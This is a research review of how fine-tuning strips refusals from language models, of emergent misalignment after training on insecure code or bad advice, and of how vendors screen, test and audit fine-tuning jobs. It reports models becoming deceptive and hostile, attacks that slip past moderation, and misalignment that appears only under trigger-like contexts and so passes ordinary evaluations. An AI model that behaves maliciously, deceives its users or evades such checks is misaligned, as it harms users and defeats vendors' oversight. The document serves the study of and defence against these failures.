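Researchers agree that fine-tuning can remove refusals but disagree about what it damages in the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established that safety training is shallow, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence compatible with that idea in selected models and settings. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers changed the order of the training material and made the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method.

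It is also unclear how much of the loss of refusals comes from changes to the first few words of a response. The 2024 experiment suggests that most of it does, since protecting five tokens prevented most of the damage. But when Tian and colleagues protected only the first position, their five models still complied with 72% of harmful coding requests on average, down from 95% without protection. Training the models on a complete refusal as well lowered the figure to 23%. A tuned model could also start to refuse and then comply. Qwen2.5-Coder had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal for 32 requests, but it went on to write harmful content for 22 of them. The two experiments used different models and protected different stretches of text, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the later one makes it hard to believe that the first few words explain the whole loss.

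Deeper safety training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 that could recover after starting a harmful answer. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this version continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that deeper training may not be enough because a model tends to continue the way it has been writing, so a harmful turn later in an answer can have the same effect as a harmful opening.

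The first explanations for why harmless data removes refusals, from 2023, were that the model forgets its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful works against its caution. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists later accounts in which refusals depend on a small share of the weights, or in which the model reverts towards what it learned in its much larger pre-training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead attributes the loss to damage in a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards refusal. Forgetting alone does not seem to explain the effect of harmful data, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples steadily displaced the internal structure associated with refusals. Several of these accounts could be true together, and harmful and harmless data may remove refusals in different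 ways.

Almost all the evidence about how fine-tuning removes refusals comes from open-weight models, because researchers need activations to train a probe and token probabilities to compare two versions of a model closely. Qi and colleagues could see only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. The model probably lost its refusals in much the same way as Llama-2, since both learned to refuse through instruction tuning and RLHF, but API customers can't check this.

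## Whether emergent misalignment is a jailbreak

Fine-tuning can also make a model malicious while leaving most of its refusals in place. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it in closed models by uploading only training examples, without a copy of the weights. Although this resembles a jailbreak, a model may turn malicious without becoming any more willing to comply with harmful requests.

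Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count bad behaviour as emergent misalignment only when fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the bad content of the answer lie outside the subject of the training data, and a general loss of ability does not explain the change. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice shows emergent misalignment if it recommends fraud to someone who asks about earning money, but not if it gives more bad medical advice, since that is what its training examples contained.

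"Emergent" here means that training on one kind of harmful behaviour brings out other kinds, according to the blogger yongzx in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. The word can mislead because AI researchers often use it for abilities that appear only in larger models.

### Where it occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. In one test, the models had to finish sentences, including one about being betrayed by a trusted person. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

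The table gives their results for GPT-4o. A higher figure is better in every row.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (accuracy) | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (accuracy) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Machiavelli (safety score) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| Sentence completion (alignment score) | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT (refusal rate) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

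TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and Machiavelli tests whether it behaves unethically to earn rewards. The insecure-code version did worse than the control by 23.1 points on deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA gap is partly due to the control improving with training, and the insecure-code version scored 12 points below the original GPT-4o on that test.

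The open-weight models were harder to misalign. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of the 12 twice, with different random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became significantly misaligned both times. Three more did so in one of the two runs. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models, but most of that correlation comes from the few largest, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

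A threshold of around 200 billion parameters could apply only to insecure code, because bad advice misaligns much smaller models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were then misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3, which has 7 billion parameters.

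These higher rates of misalignment are less surprising than they look, because bad medical advice is much closer in subject than insecure code to the questions about harm and safety that make up much of the tests. The misalignment in the advice experiments is therefore more frequent, but it generalizes less far from the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein, like Costa and Vicente, tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so emergent misalignment doesn't require a copy of the weights. Bad examples in a prompt can produce a weaker version without any training. But a model can become misaligned in this way without losing its refusals.

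### Most refusals survive

The StrongREJECT row of the table is the most direct evidence on refusals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced this test of 313 forbidden prompts. GPT-4o refused 99.0% of them before fine-tuning and 98.1% after training on insecure code. If the researchers asked each prompt once, the model failed to refuse three prompts before the training and six after it.

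By contrast, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. The models and the scoring differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. yongzx draws the same contrast from earlier results, in which models tuned on insecure code refused harmful requests more often than models tuned to comply with them, but did worse on the other safety tests.

The usual score for emergent misalignment would not reveal a loss of refusals anyway. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the procedure that most researchers have adopted from Betley and colleagues. The tuned model answers open-ended questions, and a second model grades each answer for alignment and coherence. Researchers exclude refusals and incoherent answers before calculating the misalignment rate, so a model that refused half the questions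 and answered the rest maliciously would score 100%.

Compliance and malice are thus separate properties, and a model can have either, both or neither.

| | Gives ordinary answers to innocent questions | Gives some malicious answers to innocent questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses harmful requests** | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o tuned on insecure code |
| **Complies with harmful requests** | GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on ten harmful examples; helpful-only GPT-4o, with some exceptions | Helpful-only GPT-4o tuned on bad advice |

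In the table, a jailbreak moves a model down and emergent misalignment moves it to the right. Two of the placements are partly inferred. Qi and colleagues did not test their tuned models for malice, and the model at the bottom right is placed there because OpenAI had never trained it to refuse, not because of a published refusal rate.

### A model with no refusals to lose

Both helpful-only entries come from an OpenAI team that could experiment on versions of GPT-4o unavailable to the public. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 prompts included a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world and a message from a bored user.

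To make the helpful-only version, OpenAI removed refusals from the later training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query. If emergent misalignment were only a loss of refusals, this model should already have shown it. It scored 7% on the test and behaved normally outside a few narrow areas. About half of its bad answers recommended suicide to users who had asked how to handle a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

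The team then fine-tuned it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. Because the model already didn't refuse requests, the training must have damaged something other than refusal.

The 7% also shows that the two properties are not completely independent. Wang and colleagues think the suicide recommendations were an unintended result of training the model to answer everything. When they fine-tuned the helpful-only model on harmless human-written text, its score rose to as much as three times the original, but the bad answers stayed in the same few areas. Training for compliance can evidently produce some malicious answers without producing the general pattern of emergent misalignment.

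The team also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for incorrect answers. It too became misaligned, but this time the helpful-only version was affected substantially more than the safety-trained one. The team suggests that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Safety training may therefore give some protection against emergent misalignment, even though it made no clear difference when the team supplied the answers.

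### Different weights for different failures

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, approached the question from inside the model. They searched for the weights that help it write harmful answers, giving each weight W a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the penalty −log p(answer | prompt) for a harmful answer, averaged over many examples, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the penalty changes as the weight increases. The score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. For example, a hypothetical weight of 0.5 with a ∂L/∂W of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the penalty by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely.

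The team zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed roughly one weight in 100,000 to 200,000 and sharply reduced the models' ability to write harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks.

Orgad and colleagues repeated the exercise for emergent misalignment. They identified the relevant weights using a model tuned on bad advice, zeroed those weights in the original model, and then fine-tuned it. It still learned to give the bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects than it did without the zeroing. In most cases this worked even when they identified the weights using one kind of advice and trained the model on another. Zeroing the weights behind harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment, and they conclude that the two problems are distinct.

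That negative result may have another explanation. The same researchers found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restores a pruned model's ability to write harmful answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice might likewise have rebuilt some of what the pruning removed. If so, the experiment would be weaker evidence about whether the two failures share a mechanism. The evidence also comes only from open-weight models.

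### The toxic persona

If the damage isn't a loss of refusals, it could be a change in the kind of character the model writes as. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by doctors, teachers, swindlers and villains. Later training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that training on bad advice had made the model more likely to write as a different character.

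They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they used steering, which adds a feature to the model's activations while it writes:

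h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and α sets how strongly to push. A negative α pushes away from the feature.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several other strong features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

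An invented calculation shows why training on bad advice might strengthen such a character. Suppose that a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, a careful assistant who gives a particular wrong answer 1% of the time and a malicious character who gives it 90% of the time. If w is the malicious character's share, then

p(wrong answer) = 0.9w + 0.01(1 − w)

With w at 0.001, the probability is about 0.011, and the training penalty for that answer is 4.5. Raising w to 0.5 increases the probability to about 0.46 and reduces the penalty to 0.8. The model could also reduce the penalty by learning to be wrong only about cars. But the penalty is calculated only on the training examples, so it doesn't favour this narrow solution. A stronger malicious character will affect answers on every subject.

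Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't fit this account neatly. If the model learned to write insecure code by becoming malicious, the skill and the malice should appear together. In most of their misaligned models, the skill appeared before the malice. But the character might have been growing stronger before the answers showed it. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic-persona feature become more active in some models whose misalignment score was still zero.

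Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19% of its answers were either 0 or 5. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The model's portrayal of people had become cruder, which a simple switch to an evil character wouldn't explain.

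A small amount of training can repair much of the damage from emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and their summary gives 200 as the number needed for full suppression. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, even though it was unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

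Training on harmless data can repair emergent misalignment, but it can also weaken refusals, as it did when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the everyday instructions in Alpaca. These opposite effects suggest that emergent misalignment and weakened refusals are separate problems, although the results come from different datasets and models.

### The case for calling it a jailbreak

Emergent misalignment and jailbreaks overlap more than the table suggests. In many prompt jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, and the toxic-persona feature is strongly active on such prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that their misaligned reasoning models referred to "AntiGPT" and to "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak character, in their chains of thought, although nobody had asked the models to play these characters.

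Vetter and colleagues found a similar overlap in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal and to the model's identity as an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature was active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Adding that feature to a well-behaved version of the model made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no such effect in the three models where the team tried this.

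Weaker refusal features could mean weaker refusals, but Vetter and colleagues measured malice rather than compliance, so their results don't show whether refusals weakened. The 98.1% refusal rate is for GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Bad advice resembles an ordinary chat answer more than code does, and training on it might weaken refusals more.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour with 3,202 test items. For four of them, including dangerous content and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it counts a refusal as a good outcome and a harmful answer as misalignment. A model that had lost only its refusals could therefore score as misaligned in those four categories.

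To check whether its prompts might act as jailbreaks, the team trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment on the benchmark, which rules out the test prompts as the cause. The bad training answers could still have weakened refusals, so the benchmark reports the refusal rate separately. Domingues and colleagues themselves call emergent misalignment "a related but distinct failure mode".

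The description "related but distinct" seems right. A jailbreak character and an emergently misaligned model may draw on the same pre-training material, the voice of someone without scruples. But in a jailbreak the user asks for the character to get an answer, while in emergent misalignment the character appears without being requested and, at least in GPT-4o, usually still refuses harmful requests. A single fine-tuning job could both remove refusals and produce the malicious character. The lost refusals would then make the result a jailbreak, and the malice would be an additional problem.

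### How reliable the scores are

Some of the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from very few questions. Eight prompts from the original study became a standard test, Wang and colleagues used 44, and Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues picked the eight after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. The misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

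The measured misalignment rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on crude toilet-related material, 4.5% did. A rate of 5% on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model has become malicious.

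Schreiber and Goldstein's rate for GPT-4o on the eight original questions was 7.5%, which is within the range that changing the judge can produce. The result is convincing because the control, a version trained on secure code, scored 0.2% on the same questions with the same judge. GPT-4o also got worse on TruthfulQA and the deception test, which don't depend on a few hand-picked questions.

The same doubts apply less to the claim that refusals survive. StrongREJECT has many more prompts than the original test, and the difference between 99.0% and 98.1% is tiny compared with the effect a deliberate attack can have. But the result covers only one closed model and one kind of training data.

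A single misalignment rate also may not show how a model's behavior has changed. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. For example, of two models with a 10% rate, one might flatter its users and the other might write abuse. The team trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

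### Its value for misuse

Emergent misalignment would be a poor way for someone who can have a closed model fine-tuned to get its help with a crime. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused nearly all the harmful requests on the StrongREJECT list.

The malice is also unpredictable, so it doesn't help a person who needs an answer to one particular question. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not misaligned, and the effect varied greatly with the question. The average alignment score fell 32 points below the control when a user asked what the model would wish for, but only 2 points when a user complained about a husband. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also reports wide variation for OLMo 3 across 44 questions.

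Some misaligned models also write nonsense fairly often. Vetter and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models gave incoherent answers 18% of the time after training on bad security advice, though the figure for Gemma 3 27B was under 4%. GPT-4o stayed capable but became erratic. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But when they had the model answer the same moral question ten times as the same imagined person, its ratings differed by at least four points out of five in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

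The worst drawback for a criminal is that an emergently misaligned GPT-4o may deceive its own user. A person following dangerous instructions needs them to be correct, and this model has become less truthful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that the prompt jailbreaks most effective at making safety-trained models willing to answer also tended to reduce the quality of answers from Dolphin, a model that answers without a jailbreak. It therefore recommends judging a jailbreak on both willingness and ability. The misaligned GPT-4o does badly on willingness, and its honesty is doubtful even when it does answer.

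The people most at risk are those who use a tuned model in good faith. A company might train a customer-service model on faulty data and find that it gives customers dangerous advice. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately tamper with a company's training data. Such sabotage can do serious harm even if the attacker never gets an answer to a forbidden request.

Emergent misalignment is therefore limited evidence against the argument that only open-weight models are exposed. It doesn't show that outsiders can remove a closed model's refusals, which Qi and colleagues did show for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

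### Stopping before it appears

Emergent misalignment from insecure code often develops late in training, which makes it easier to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open-weight models at regular intervals and tested each copy for its skill at the training task and for misalignment. They measured the skill as a share of what the model would eventually learn:

task progress = (S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_final) × 100%

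S₀ is the model's code-security score before training, S is the saved copy's score, and S_final is the score at the end of training. The score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. If it fell from 90 to 40 over the whole of training, a copy that scored 45 would have made 90% of the progress.

In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the researchers found a copy of the model that had made at least 90% of the progress in learning the task and was not significantly more misaligned than the control. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared.

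Refusals can disappear much sooner. In the 2024 experiment, Llama-2 lost most of its refusals within four updates. The models and training methods differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, stopping training early looks much less promising against an attack on refusals, and an attacker would have no reason to do it anyway.

The method also worked less well with medical advice. At the last saved copy without significant misalignment, the models had made on average only 39% of their training progress, measured by the fall in the penalty, and none had reached 90%. Reckless health advice is close to what the misalignment test measures, so a model can hardly learn to give it without also scoring as misaligned.

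OpenAI's service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the finished model, so they could not pick an earlier copy of GPT-4o. Instead, they lowered the learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. The alignment gap between the insecure-code version and the control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one lower rate, so a better setting may exist.

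Stopping fine-tuning early may sometimes hide the misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under a prompt that called for evil behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B reached 43% to 48% under several hostile prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. A tuned model can therefore pass an ordinary test and still misbehave under a hostile prompt, which makes it harder for a vendor to decide whether the model is safe to host.

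## What a vendor can check when it runs the fine-tuning

When a customer orders fine-tuning through an API, the vendor knows who placed the order, holds the training data and the finished model, and handles every prompt the customer sends afterwards. The customer chooses the data and perhaps a few settings, but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) assumes that even an attacker can't change the model's design or the training method. The vendor therefore has several chances to stop a harmful job, including before training starts.

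### The customer and the file

A vendor can ask customers for proof of identity, approve them one at a time, or accept only those it already knows, as OpenAI now does. Such rules can keep out strangers and people it has banned, but the vendor can't use them to predict what an accepted customer will upload. They also don't help an honest customer whose everyday data happens to weaken a model's refusals.

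The vendor can also screen the uploaded file. Microsoft's 2025 page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for four kinds of content: violence, sexual material, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds content above a severity threshold, which customers can't change, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories. The four categories don't include fraud or hacking, so a file full of advice on either might pass.

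A longer list of categories would help only with data that looks harmful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but those instructions contain little that a content filter would flag. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) acknowledges that a vendor may be unable to tell whether a customer's data contains harmful or disguised examples.

Two studies show that screening training data may catch little when an attacker tries to evade it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight attacks from earlier research through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and basic content moderation of the training data detected none of them. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested OpenAI's moderation tool on seven cipher attacks, and it caught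 at most 0.2% of the harmful material in each. Both teams chose attacks that are hard to spot, so these results don't show how well screening works against a careless attacker.

### Constraints during training

Before any customer fine-tunes a model, its developer can try to make the guardrails harder to remove. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* proposes one such defence, which needs no access to customers' data and doesn't slow the finished model down. But *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences fail if the fine-tuning continues long enough.

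The vendor can also change the training itself, since the customer's job runs on the vendor's machines. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared five ways of doing this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. Without a defence, 4.0% to 26.3% of the model's answers to general questions were then misaligned.

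Mixing in selected harmless examples gave the best overall results. To select them, the team started from a public collection of ordinary requests with good answers, and gave each example a score:

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

L_al is the original, well-behaved model's training penalty per token on the answer. L_mis is the average penalty across several models that the team deliberately misaligned, and ε is a small number that keeps the score from becoming huge when L_al is close to zero. If the penalty is 0.8 for the original model and averages 1.6 for the misaligned models, the score is about 1. If the misaligned models average 0.9 instead, the score is only about 0.1. A high score means that misaligned models are much less likely than the original to give that answer, so training on it should work against misalignment.

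The team enlarged the training set by 5% with high-scoring examples, which cut emergent misalignment by an average of 94.3% across the four sets. Randomly chosen examples from the same collection cut it by about 87% and produced more incoherent answers.

A defence that stops customers from teaching the model anything would be useless, so the team also tested the methods on three harmless tasks. The first was arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign, for example, stood for another operation. The second was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The third was ordinary mathematics, taught to a smaller Qwen model by reinforcement learning.

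| Method | Average cut in emergent misalignment | Swapped arithmetic (accuracy) | Faroese (accuracy) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| Selected harmless data | 94.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% | 91.3% (with unselected data) |
| Persona vector | 96.6% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.4% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
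| Feature-distance penalty | 2.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% | Not reported |

The arithmetic column gives results for the easiest version with swapped symbols. Most figures come from a single training run, so gaps of a few points may mean little.

The persona-vector method adds a direction associated with evil answers to the model's activations during training, and the vendor removes it afterwards. The added direction already makes bad answers more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce them. The method prevented slightly more misalignment than the selected data did, but after reinforcement learning with it, the model answered fewer mathematics questions correctly than the 66.3% it had managed before training.

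The KL penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the tuned model's predictions close to the original's. This discourages every change in behaviour, harmful or not, and here it prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. Inoculation prompting, which trains the model under an instruction to misbehave and then drops the instruction, left more than half of the misalignment in place. The feature-distance penalty, which discourages changes to the model's internal activations, had almost no effect.

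The selected data did little visible harm to performance on these tasks. It also didn't stop the model from learning harmful behaviour from the customer's own data. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to medical questions 52.4% of the time with the defence and 51.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a strength because they want customers to be able to teach a model a narrow task, even one that is bad but relatively harmless. A vendor worried about misuse may consider it a weakness.

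Their best method is also an odd fit for protecting guardrails, because the team removed refusals from the added data. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, but they made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The main comparison measured malice, coherence and learning, not whether the model still refused harmful requests. The 94.3% is therefore evidence only about emergent misalignment, and a customer trying to train out refusals might succeed despite the added data.

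### Testing the tuned model

After training, the vendor can test the new model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes tests in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks them for the same four kinds of content it looks for in the training data.

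These tests can catch a model that has lost its refusals after training on harmless-looking data, even if screening the data found nothing wrong. They can also block harmless models. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* (undated), a customer complains that a variant of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's tests after training on data about planning data analysis, though the same data had passed before. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

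A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, first on their own and then with a system prompt that made the context resemble the coding examples.

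GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, whatever the mixture. With the coding context, the rate was 22.3% for one mixture and 25.0% for another. GPT-4.1's rate was below 2.1% on the plain questions, but 31.2% and 43.3% with the coding context. The bad behaviour went well beyond insecure code, as it does in ordinary emergent misalignment, but it appeared mainly when something in the prompt resembled the training data.

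In another experiment, all the harmful training examples concerned a single subject. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time when a question touched on that subject, but gave none on matching questions that left it out. It also scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. A vendor that tested it only with TruthfulQA and questions that left out the subject would have missed the misalignment.

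A vendor that averages results over all its test prompts can easily miss this. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 resembles a customer's training data, and the tuned model misbehaves on a quarter of those prompts. The vendor would expect one bad answer in 4,000. A test that tolerates a few failures would pass the model, but a customer who uses it mainly for the work it was trained on would often get bad answers.

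The same problem casts some doubt on the defences used during training. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data could hide misalignment rather than remove it, and that inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Kaczér and colleagues used the same eight questions, each in three formats, so some of the misalignment they seemed to prevent may have survived in contexts they didn't test. They chose their harmless examples more carefully, though, and the mixing experiments don't show whether such selection would have solved the problem.

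Further training afterwards worked better. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, even with the coding context. That is above the original model's rate of zero but far below 25%.

### Tests built from the customer's data

Unlike an outside tester, a vendor can read the training data and write its tests to match. Egler, Schulman and Carlini automated this by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and asking it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on the eight attacks and five harmless jobs, running 20 audits of each.

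The table shows the share of attack audits that the system flagged at thresholds allowing false-alarm rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and the standard set | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, both models and a set adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
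| All of the last row's tools, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor could send prompts to both the original model and the fine-tuned one and compare their answers. The standard set of requests worked poorly on its own because several of the fine-tuned models behaved well on ordinary harmful requests and badly only on requests suited to the attack. Letting the auditor adapt the requests to the training data raised the detection rate, with no false alarms allowed, from 1.9% to 45.3%.

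The headline detection rate of 56.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, is fragile. Only 100 audits were of harmless jobs, so 1% means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%. Some high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A skilled auditor may also jailbreak a good model on its own, which gives the vendor no information about the customer.

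One fix was to run ten audits and have another auditor review them. When the auditors had access to only the training data and the two models, this caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Egler and colleagues published their results in October 2025, and a newer model might well do better as the auditor.

A vendor with many customers would still have trouble acting on such scores. Let π be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged job really is malicious is

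P = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten jobs in 10,000 are malicious. With d at 56.2% and f at 1%, the vendor flags about six malicious jobs and 100 honest ones, so P, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious, is about 5%. Rejecting every flagged job would annoy many paying customers. Having staff review them all takes time, but it might be reasonable for the vendor's most capable models.

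If the vendor let a rejected customer keep submitting malicious jobs, and each had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three would get through is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. Assuming independence favors the attacker, since a vendor that has caught someone once will presumably look harder the next time. But it can do that only if it knows that the same person submitted the jobs, so identity checks make the later tests more useful.

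### Filters, logs and revocation

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuning removed nearly all the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. This happened even where moderation was in place.

A vendor could reply that it still runs the model. It can filter the answers, investigate the account and shut the variant down. Of the vendor's controls, the FAR.AI study tested only moderation, so its findings don't cover filters on a model in use, account checks or revocation. The reply is therefore reasonable, but these controls don't restore the model's own refusals, and the protection depends on which controls the vendor actually operates and how well they work.

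The most immediate check is an external filter, such as the one Microsoft runs with its hosted OpenAI models. It rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, and has optional classifiers for attempted jailbreaks. A filter like this may stop a graphic answer but miss a wrong dose in calm medical advice or a security hole in working code, because neither error resembles those four kinds of content.

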